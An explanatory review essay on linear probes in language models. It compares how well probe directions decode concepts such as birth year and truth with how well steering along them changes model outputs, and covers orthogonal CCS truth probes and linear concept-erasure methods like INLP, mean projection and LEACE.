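The best possible predictor of such strings tracks a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After a single A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and the next symbol is A with probability 0.67. Shai and colleagues recovered the belief from the final activations using linear regression, with a mean squared error of only 0.0003, but they did not intervene along the directions they found.

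Emneby and colleagues fed this trained network every string of one to eight symbols, 9,840 in all, and weighted each string by its probability. The data therefore have no sampling noise. The target has three numbers that add up to one, so the probe's three weight vectors lie in a plane. To compare two planes, they report the larger of the two principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines.

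For a real language model, they chose birth years in Llama-2-7B because earlier work had shown that a usable direction exists. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) shifted activations in the larger Llama-2-13B, which made it give later and later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper. If a probe fails in this setting, the cause is probably the probe rather than the lack of a usable direction.

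Each of the 8,000 prompts gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe to predict the true birth year from the 4,096-dimensional activation at the last token of the name in layer 8. They used the expected decade as the output, which is the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the model's probabilities.

### Interchange and a reference direction

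The intervention in Llama was an interchange between two people. The model processes a base prompt, say for someone born in the 1920s, but with one coordinate of the activation copied from a source prompt for someone born in the 1980s. For a unit direction v,

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

If the model uses v to represent birth year, the interchange should move the expected decade to the source's decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the interchange and the source's actual decade.

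In the toy network, Emneby and colleagues instead made the smallest change to the activation that would move the probe's reading to a target belief. They did this for 496 target beliefs from each of three starting points, and compared the network's output with the prediction that the target belief implies.

Emneby and colleagues also wanted a direction that did not depend on decoding, so they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from a random direction or subspace, performs interchanges along it, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the direction or subspace by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network stays frozen. Emneby and colleagues ran DAS with a single direction in Llama and a plane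 in the toy network.

### Good decoding without an effect

The table shows results for the unpenalized probe, the ridge probe whose penalty gave the lowest intervention loss, and DAS. DAS is not a probe, so its decoding loss comes from a regression fitted afterwards to the coordinates it selected.

| Network | Direction | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
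|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Unpenalized | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Toy | Ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalized | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

In Llama, the intervention loss is 13.7 with no intervention at all. The unpenalized probe explained 93% of the variance in birth year on its training data, yet interchanges along it did not reduce this loss. The DAS direction explained only 31% of the variance but had the largest effect. In the toy network, the penalty increased the decoding loss about 40-fold and cut the intervention loss about 110-fold.

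Ridge and DAS still leave large errors in Llama. If we take square roots, the typical error falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because the model may not know the source's birth decade, and some may come from moving only one coordinate. Heinzerling and Inui found that birth year and similar properties were spread over two to six dimensions.

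The covariance-weighted cosine between two directions, which is the correlation between their scores, is much higher here than the ordinary cosine. For least squares, it follows directly from the decoding losses. On the training data, the scores of the unpenalized and ridge probes in Llama correlate at 0.90 or more, although their angles to DAS imply that the two directions are at least 58 degrees apart. The unpenalized and DAS directions have an ordinary cosine of only 0.09, but their scores correlate at 0.58.

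The unpenalized directions have so little effect partly because the interventions along them are small. An interchange moves the activation only as far as the two people differ along v. Judging by the variances, that distance is typically about 0.2 for the unpenalized direction in Llama, 2.8 for ridge and 4.1 for DAS. The contrast is far greater in the toy network, because when a probe's weights are very large, a tiny change in the activation is enough to change the belief it decodes.

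Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a swap does nothing when both inputs have nearly the same value along the direction. So the experiment shows that the natural variation along the unpenalized direction hardly affects the output. Emneby and colleagues did not compare steps of equal length, which would show whether a larger change along that direction would also have little effect on the output.

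### Held-out data catch only one of the bad probes

An ordinary test on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama but not in the toy network. When Emneby and colleagues trained the Llama probes on 80% of the prompts, the unpenalized probe's decoding loss rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy network, the unpenalized probe had the lower loss on strings outside the training split (0.00043, against 0.0049 for the ridge probe), although steering with the unpenalized probe still had virtually no effect.

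The Llama results are also weak evidence that more data would not fix the unpenalized direction, though this is an inference from textbook formulas, not a result in the paper. For least squares with p parameters and n examples, the expected training error is s(1 − p/n) and the error on new data is roughly s·n/(n − p), where s is the error of the best possible linear probe. The training loss of 0.067 on 8,000 examples implies that s is about 0.14. For 6,400 examples, the formulas then predict a training error of 0.05 and an error on new data of 0.38, which match the reported values.

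If s is 0.14, the best linear probe for birth year would have half the error of the ridge probe, and the information that ridge misses must lie largely in the quiet components that the penalty suppresses. So those components probably carry information about birth year as well as noise, and an unpenalized probe with unlimited data would still use that information.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether individual components in Llama covaried with birth year beyond sampling noise. They used half the prompts to find the components and the other half to measure the covariances, and 3,976 of the 4,096 covariances were within three standard errors of zero. That fits their account, but the test can't rule out that many components are weakly correlated with birth year. With 4,000 prompts, a true correlation of 0.01 would usually be indistinguishable from noise, and 3,976 uncorrelated components with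 correlations of that size would together explain about 40% of the variance in birth year.

The toy network is the clearest evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, because its data have no noise. Emneby and colleagues don't establish why the quiet components in that network covary with the belief.

### Searching among the heaviest components

When Emneby and colleagues interchanged one principal component at a time, the components with most of the unpenalized probe's weight had almost no effect on the output. Because these components might still have an effect in combination, the researchers ran DAS again, restricted to combinations of the components with the heaviest unpenalized weights. They found no direction with an appreciable effect in either network.

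The search was nearly exhaustive in the toy network, where seven components held over 99.9% of the probe's squared weight. In Llama it covered 100 components, which held 34.8% of the squared weight. The remaining 65% is spread thinly over thousands of components. Some combination of those could still be effective, but the probe is unlikely to have found one, because the interchange along the full probe direction failed.

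### A direction with almost no variance

A single component of the toy network, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounts for 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. The toy result may therefore be a numerical accident. Emneby and colleagues do not explain where the component comes from or report a fit without it, so what follows is inference.

The likely source is layer normalization, which transformers apply to activations at several points, including where Emneby and colleagues fitted their probe. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, rescales the result, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows that if no gain is zero, every output minus the bias is orthogonal to one fixed vector, whose entries are the reciprocals of the gains. In exact arithmetic,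 the variance along that vector would be zero. A variance of 10⁻¹⁸ means a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹, small enough to be rounding error, since 32-bit numbers carry only about seven significant digits.

The failure to steer probably doesn't depend on this component. Even with its huge weight, it changes the probe's reading by far less than the decoding error, so a probe without it would decode just as well. The remaining weights would still lie along directions with a variance of very roughly 10⁻⁷, tens of millions of times less than for the ridge probe. The restricted search covered nearly all of the remaining weight and found no effective direction.

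The angle of 89.8 degrees is harder to defend. It is the larger of two principal angles, and that angle will be close to 90 degrees whenever one plane nearly contains an empty direction and the other is nearly orthogonal to it. Deleting the component and refitting would show how much of the angle remains. The Llama angle is less affected because no single component dominates the probe there.

### Choosing the penalty by its effect

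The ridge probes in the table had an advantage because Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen by decoding alone, then picked the one with the lowest intervention loss. They also chose layer 8 because interventions with ridge probes worked best there. With so few candidates, chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 13.7 to 7.1. The selection still matters in practice, since most people who fit probes choose the penalty by accuracy on held-out data.

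Choosing the penalty by held-out decoding would have failed in the toy network, because the unpenalized probe also decoded better on held-out strings. For Llama, Emneby and colleagues report held-out losses only for the unpenalized probe and the selected ridge probe, so we don't know whether the penalty with the best held-out decoding would also have steered well. In both networks, decoding loss on the full dataset rose steadily with the penalty, while intervention loss fell and then rose again. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by intervention, which requires knowing the correct output. Someone who knows the correct output could also run DAS, although choosing among a dozen probes is simpler.

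Choosing by intervention loss also favours directions near DAS, which minimizes the same kind of loss. Emneby and colleagues reply that selection can only choose among directions that decoding produced. This is a good reply because unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, yet one of a dozen decoding probes was within 26.3 degrees of a direction that DAS had found without decoding.

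### How far to trust the reference

DAS also has weaknesses. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance, and found that it gained more control over the output as the hidden layer grew far larger than the input. In their main experiments, they reported the best of three random starts. Emneby and colleagues report only one DAS solution per network. Measuring the angle between two independent runs would show whether the 26.3-degree difference is larger than the variation between DAS runs.

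Makelov and colleagues describe how an interchange can give a misleading result. Suppose one direction, u, distinguishes the two inputs but has no influence on later layers, and an orthogonal direction, r, influences them but has the same value for both inputs. If the inputs differ by D along u, interchanging along v = (u + r)/√2 adds D/2 along u, which has no effect, and D/2 along r, which changes the output. The intervention looks like a success although the network was not using either direction to tell the inputs apart.

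Emneby and colleagues say they limit this risk by copying only values that the source activation has. That isn't enough, because the interchange in this example copies such values too. The ridge probe is better evidence. A probe gives no weight to a direction like r, which has no covariance with the target, and a direction like u has no effect by itself. Yet the ridge direction, which came from decoding, reduced the intervention loss nearly as much as DAS. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, and Emneby and colleagues intervened there.

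Even when an edit along one direction has a trustworthy effect, edits along other directions can have a similar one. Heinzerling and Inui edited Llama-2-13B's activations along six components, one at a time. At full strength, each edit changed the birth year the model gave for Popper from 1902 to a later year, between 1929 and 2012 depending on the component. The DAS direction in the smaller model may likewise be one of several that change the model's answer.

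These results come from one concept in one language model and from the toy transformer. Emneby and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula for the weights applies only to regression, whereas most probes are classifiers.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Marks and Tegmark (2023) had already distinguished accuracy from causal effect for classifiers. In *The Geometry of Truth*, they looked for directions in Llama-2 models that separate true from false statements. They compared logistic regression with the difference of means and gave a geometric reason to expect the two methods to find different directions.

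Suppose truth moves the activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature moves it by a large random amount along (1, 1)/√2. The difference of means is along (1, 0), because the unrelated feature averages out. But scores along (1, 0) are noisy, because the unrelated feature also changes the first coordinate. Scores along (1, −1) cancel that feature and separate the classes perfectly, so a good classifier uses that direction, which is 45 degrees from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark proved more generally that logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ when the classes are normally distributed with a common covariance matrix Σ and difference of means δ.

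Marks and Tegmark then tested the directions by intervention. Each prompt gave the model a few Spanish words with translations, each labelled true or false, and one more to label. They added the probe direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse for true statements. None of the probes below were trained on the Spanish statements.

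| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Locations of cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Comparisons of numbers | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Comparisons of numbers | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
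| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark report that the different kinds of probe had very similar accuracies on the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference of means had several times the effect. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap mostly disappeared, and for cities logistic regression was better at turning true into false. Training on statements together with their opposites, another possible remedy, also changed the effects but did not always improve them.

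Step length again complicates the comparison. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it once raised the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The step along a direction at an angle θ to the difference of means is therefore cos θ times as long as the difference-of-means step. In the two-dimensional example, the difference-of-means step is (2, 0) and the logistic step is (1, −1). If later layers read truth along (1, −1), the two steps have the same effect. If they read it along (1, 0), the logistic step has half the effect of the other, and if they read it along (1, 1), it has none.

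EleutherAI, a research group, argued that the difference of means, δ, succeeds because it is the best choice in the worst case. Any linear readout that gives true statements a higher average score than false ones must have a positive dot product with δ, so adding δ raises every such readout. Adding a direction that isn't a positive multiple of δ fails to raise at least one of them. The difference of means is therefore a safe choice for someone who doesn't know how the network reads the concept, but this doesn't show that the network uses that direction.

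The rows for likely and unlikely text show that an intervention can change a model's answer through a neighbouring concept, so a causal effect alone does not establish that a probe has found the intended one. Those probes learned to distinguish probable from improbable endings of text that made no factual claims, yet the difference of means still shifted the 13-billion-parameter model's truth judgements by 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements.

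The ridge formula connects this comparison to the Llama and toy experiments. With two classes, the covariance between activation and label is proportional to δ. Ridge regression on the labels therefore gives the direction Σ⁻¹δ when λ = 0 and approaches the direction of δ as λ grows, so the two methods roughly correspond to the two ends of a sweep over λ.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment across several models and layers. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

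A logistic probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where it lies on this range. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) fitted logistic truth probes with three penalty strengths and with no penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000, but which features had the largest weights changed so much that the study left logistic regression out of its main analysis. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the penalty of a hallucination probe over a 10,000-fold range and concluded that the direction was robust because the detection score was nearly constant, but a constant score alone doesn't show that the direction is robust.

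But the choice of method does not always matter. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions from logistic regression and the difference of means for two concepts in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the mean cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees) in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

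## Twenty orthogonal truth probes in one model

In the refits described so far, the new probe's direction could be close to the old one. A stricter test requires the second probe to be orthogonal to the first and measures how far accuracy falls. Fabien Roger (2023) ran this test on truth probes in two language models and continued to twenty mutually orthogonal directions, as reported in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

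The probes came from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that looks for a truth probe without using labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. The method and both models are now dated, but the experiment still shows how weakly a probe's accuracy can constrain its direction.

### A truth probe without labels

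An ordinary truth probe is trained on statements that people have labelled, so it may track what people believe rather than what the model represents as true. Instead of labels, CCS uses the logical constraint that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

Burns and colleagues wrote out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations x⁺ and x⁻. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻, so that the probe would not simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each activation a probability of being true, p = σ(w·x + b), where σ is an increasing function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

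(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and picks "yes" if the result is above 0.5. This happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, or equivalently when w·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. The bias cancels, so the answer depends only on the probe direction.

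A consistent and confident probe has the same CCS loss whether it gets every answer right or every answer wrong, so Burns and colleagues computed the test accuracy for both signs and kept the higher one. CCS averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Taking the top principal component of the differences x⁺ − x⁻ gave 70.1%.

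Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss. Their proof does not guarantee that this probe is linear, but a linear one exists when there are few enough examples. By the same counting of equations as for labelled data, a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero for about 2,000 pairs in general position, with any assignment of answers that includes both a yes and a no. Burns and colleagues trained on at most 600 questions per dataset, though usually with several phrasings of each.

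The trained CCS probes did overfit. Roger found that their loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4. They often rated both answers to a question as true, or both as false. Accuracy stayed high because the correct answer still tended to get the higher probability.

### Twenty rounds

Roger used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, trained only to predict the next token. Their activations have 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, respectively. The probes take activations from the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder, the part of the network that processes the input, and from the last layer of GPT-J. All experiments used 10 random seeds and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so the results describe questions on which truth is easy to decode.

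The recursive version of CCS, an idea that Roger credits to Nora Belrose, trains the first probe as usual. In round k it trains a new one under the constraint

w_k · w_j = 0 for every earlier round j.

This amounts to deleting all the earlier directions from the activations and starting again.

For probes trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds, especially in UnifiedQA. Deleting the first direction there lowered it from 92% to 91%. (In a much larger model, Ying and colleagues later found five mutually orthogonal truth directions that all worked across their datasets.)

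At most one of the twenty probes can be close to any given direction. The squared cosines between a unit vector t and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so for twenty directions the root-mean-square cosine is at most 1/√20, or about 0.22, which corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees. For any choice of the model's "truth direction", most of these probes are therefore nearly perpendicular to it and still classify well.

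Results on GPT-J were more erratic. When Roger added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate at the last layer, while logistic regression did not. So the information was still linearly available, but CCS no longer found a direction that used it well. The added text reduced accuracy less eight layers earlier.

### What an untrained probe scores

As a baseline, Roger tested untrained CCS probes with random starting weights. They averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

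The 75% average depends on choosing each direction's sign after seeing the labels. A random draw is as likely to give −w as w, and −w gets right exactly the questions that w gets wrong, so the average would otherwise be 50%. If the scores were unrelated to the answers, however, choosing the better sign on 400 test questions would give only about 52%. Most random directions must therefore carry information about the answer, although the probe's sign can't be determined without labels.

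A rough calculation shows how much. Let s² be the variance in x⁺ − x⁻ that comes from which answer is correct, divided by all the other variance. If that other variance is roughly normal and spread over many dimensions, random probes with the better sign have an average accuracy of

½ + arctan(s)/π,

which is 75% when s = 1. On those datasets, then, the correct answer would account for about half of all the variance in the differences. That fits the good performance of the top principal component.

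A co-author of the CCS paper replied in the comments that the result was further evidence that accurate directions can be easy to find, but doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. The co-author added that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts errors fivefold. Farquhar and colleagues used random probes as their baseline. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a later software package that Roger helped write. The package handles the ambiguous sign by learning to rescale the probe's scores.

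Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so twenty untrained probes would also be nearly orthogonal and would average 75% accuracy on the easiest datasets. The recursive experiment is surprising because its probes' accuracy stayed close to that of the first trained probe.

### Why different seeds agreed

Roger trained CCS ten times on each dataset, using different seeds, and computed the cosine between every pair of directions. On the datasets where CCS was accurate (UnifiedQA's datasets and film reviews in GPT-J), the runs ended in roughly the same direction, even though twenty good orthogonal directions were available and the CCS loss is not convex.

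"Roughly" is a loose standard here, since Roger considers a cosine of 0.4 already quite large in so many dimensions. A cosine of 0.4 is far above chance but still corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. If the runs shared one component and otherwise differed at random, a cosine of 0.4 between them would put each run's direction about 51 degrees from the shared component.

Agreement between seeds can also come from the training objective. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) trained CCS on Llama-2-7B with each term of the loss removed in turn. The min term rewards extreme scores, and scores are most extreme along directions where the activations vary a lot, for weights of a given length. With that term alone, accuracy on statements about cities was 98%, against 99% for the full loss. With the consistency term alone, it was 70%. The directions found with the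 consistency term alone on film reviews had almost no component along the main axes of variation. So seeds can agree because one high-variance direction stands out, even if many others would classify about as well.

Probes trained from different random seeds can learn different features when the data contain a second prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights. Many, but not all, learned to detect the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompts described a character, Alice, whose views implied certain wrong answers about companies, and almost half of the probes learned Alice's answers.

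Schouten and Bloem found a way to predict this. They replaced the CCS loss with an eigenvalue problem that has no random start. Solving it gives a list of orthogonal directions, ranked by how closely x⁺ and x⁻ cancel along them relative to how much the activations vary there. On Amazon reviews, where CCS had the same accuracy with all 30 seeds, one eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest. Where accuracy varied between seeds, the eigenvalues were more even. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

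### One deletion that defeats every probe

Roger also deleted a different direction from the activations, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. After this one deletion, new CCS and supervised probes both fell to about 50% accuracy, because the two classes no longer differed in their means.

Deleting the CCS direction had lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Based on that result alone, a researcher might conclude that truth is spread too widely across the network's activations to remove, whereas testing only the difference of means might suggest that it occupies a single direction. Roger advised against using CCS directions for ablation experiments. The CCS author agreed and thought that supervised probes were probably unsuitable too.

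Roger made both deletions on stored activations and measured their effect by fitting new probes. The experiment did not test whether the deletions would have changed the models' answers, so it compares directions and accuracies but not causal effects.

### Twenty bits, or none

Collin Burns had suggested that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so a few bits would be enough to identify the model's actual beliefs. Roger's estimate from the twenty probes was higher. Choosing one of the twenty takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. But Roger had found in earlier experiments, which the post does not show, that linear combinations of the probes were often good probes too, after some adjustment of their scale and bias. If each probe can be either in or out of the combination, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, and choosing among them takes 20 bits. Roger considered this a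 minimum, since the weights need not be just 0 or 1.

The CCS author accepted that the method had not found a uniquely good direction but questioned whether the number of directions mattered. If all the directions in the 20-dimensional subspace sort inputs into true and false in roughly the same way, they are equivalent for answering questions. Many hyperplanes can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space. On this view, choosing among a million combinations that give the same answers requires no bits.

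The disagreement is about a statement in Roger's post that orthogonal probes use "completely different information", which is not true in general. One commenter pointed out that the covariance of two probes' scores is wᵀΣv, not w·v, where w and v are the probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This covariance is zero for every orthogonal pair only if the activations vary equally in all directions, and real activations are far from doing so.

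Two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the same questions must give mostly the same answers. They would disagree on 17% of the questions if they never made the same mistake, about 16% if their mistakes were independent, and 1% if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. Roger did not report how often the probes disagreed or how strongly their scores were correlated, either of which would have helped to show how similar their answers were.

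As another test, a commenter suggested combining the twenty probes. If each were right 91% of the time and their errors were independent, summing their scores would give nearly perfect accuracy. Roger expected little improvement, because a sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe and training could have found it directly. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it. Supervised probes on UnifiedQA averaged 89.8% in the original paper, which suggests that no near-perfect linear combination exists and that the errors overlap considerably. The comparison is imperfect because that average includes harder datasets than the ones Roger used.

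In a separate thread, a commenter argued that orthogonal directions can carry almost the same information, and gave the example of data in which every coordinate is a noisy copy of one variable. A version with twenty coordinates reproduces most of Roger's results. Each coordinate is y, which is +1 for true and −1 for false, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. The coordinates give twenty orthogonal, almost perfect probes whose scores correlate at 0.99. Deleting one coordinate leaves true and false just as easy to separate. Random probes average about 97% accuracy once the better sign is chosen. Deleting the direction that weights all twenty coordinates equally, which is the difference of means, leaves only noise. Probes trained from different seeds could also agree closely here. Even if the first probe were only 10 degrees from that equal-weight direction, a second, orthogonal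 probe could still be almost perfect.

Roger replied that the data are redundant in one sense but not another. Many directions predict the answer, but there is at least one direction whose deletion alone removes the information about truth. Both findings are compatible with one underlying variable, so twenty orthogonal probes are not evidence of twenty separate notions of truth.

The functional-equivalence reply is incomplete, because probes can agree on one set of questions and disagree on another. Burns and colleagues hoped to use CCS to find answers that a model represents but people don't know, and for those questions there are no labels for choosing between probes. On the datasets Roger used, the correct answer and the answer a person would give are nearly always the same, so a probe for either would score well. Telling the two probes apart requires inputs where those answers differ,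 such as the ones used with the probes that learned Alice's opinion.

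## Removing a concept step by step or in one step

People who remove concepts from activations had already seen the contrast Roger found between deleting a probe's direction and deleting the difference of means. Some want a classifier that cannot rely on gender or race, and others want to see whether a network can still do its task without a concept. For some years, a popular method was to delete one probe direction after another. Later work showed that deleting one direction is enough for a concept with two classes. The reason also determines what one can conclude from a long series of accurate, mutually orthogonal probes.

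### One probe after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method fits a linear classifier for the concept and removes the classifier's direction from every activation. It repeats these steps on the resulting activations until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. If each classifier's training starts from zero weights, each new direction is orthogonal to all earlier ones, because the activations no longer have any component along the removed directions.

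The first test used GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors. These vectors are fixed, whereas activations are computed from an input, but linear probes work on both in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and measured each word's component along the difference. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female, and 7,500 words with almost no component as neutral.

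At first, a linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy. After 10 rounds of INLP, a new classifier reached 54.4%, and after 35 rounds, 49.3%. Removing ten hand-picked vector differences instead, such as "woman" minus "man", left accuracy at 80.7%. In a second experiment, on 393,423 short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 to 300 classifiers, depending on how they represented the text, with 300 for BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions.

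They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace of the word vectors. (They count one direction per round. A classifier for three classes can have three weight vectors, so 35 rounds may have deleted as many as 105 directions.)

### One deletion along the difference of means

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated these experiments with mean projection, a simpler method that deletes only the direction of δ, the difference between the two class means. After one deletion, a new classifier for male and female words had an accuracy of 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach. With neutral words as a third class, accuracy was 34.2% after two deletions and 34.9% after 12 rounds of INLP, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

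Mean projection also disturbed the word vectors less than INLP did. For 40 random words, it changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, while INLP changed 43.

Cosines between word vectors agreed better with human ratings of word similarity after INLP than after mean projection, mostly because INLP removed more dimensions, whatever they contained. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, but only to 0.385 after mean projection. Most of the increase under INLP came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could hardly detect gender any more. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 random deletions, the correlation averaged 0.478, and 35 random deletions alone gave 0.447.

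On the biographies, deleting one difference of means for each of the 28 professions still let a classifier using BERT predict the profession with 75.2% accuracy, against 74.7% after INLP. INLP did somewhat better at its purpose there, reducing the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession. It cut that gap by 64%, against 52% for the 28 deletions.

### Why equal means are enough

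A concept is linearly erased when no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as squared error or logistic loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

The first half of the proof assumes that the class means are equal. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so it has the same average score for every class. Its average loss is therefore at least that of always outputting that score.

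If the means of two classes differ by δ, some linear probe beats the best constant guess under the logistic loss. At that guess, all weights are zero and the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of positive examples. A small step along δ therefore lowers the loss.

Deleting the direction of δ makes the two means equal, because δ is the difference between them. Deleting one direction is therefore enough for any two-class concept, however many dimensions the activations have.

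The theorem is about loss, and a linear classifier can still be accurate when the class means are equal. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 in the first class, and in the second is 1 90% of the time and −9 otherwise. Both class means are 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues see such outliers as the main weakness of mean projection. They describe a version based on a high-dimensional median, which guarantees a minimum number of misclassifications but takes too long to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions.

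### Why deleting the best probe is not enough

INLP takes many rounds because the direction it deletes is usually not δ. As Marks and Tegmark showed, the best probe for normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix Σ is w = Σ⁻¹δ, so δ = Σw. Take any direction u orthogonal to w. Deleting w leaves the component along u untouched, and along u the class means still differ by

δ·u = uᵀΣw.

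The right-hand side is the within-class covariance between the scores u·h and w·h. The concept therefore remains decodable along every orthogonal direction whose score covaries with the probe's score within the classes. Such directions exist unless w is parallel to δ.

An example with two coordinates shows the effect. Let δ = (3, 0), and let each coordinate have variance 1 within each class, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it carries no information about the concept by itself, but it shares most of its noise with the first, and a probe can use it to cancel that noise. The first coordinate alone gives an accuracy of 93.3%. The best probe points along (5, −4), separates the class means by five standard deviations and reaches 99.4%.

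Deleting (5, −4) leaves only the component along (4, 5). The means still differ by 12/√41, or about 1.87, along that direction, and the standard deviation is about 1.33, so a new probe is right about 76% of the time. Deleting δ instead leaves only the second coordinate, and accuracy falls to 50%. The best probe and δ are 39 degrees apart.

INLP would then delete (4, 5) as well. It would have found two orthogonal directions that both predict the concept, even though the class means differ along only one axis.

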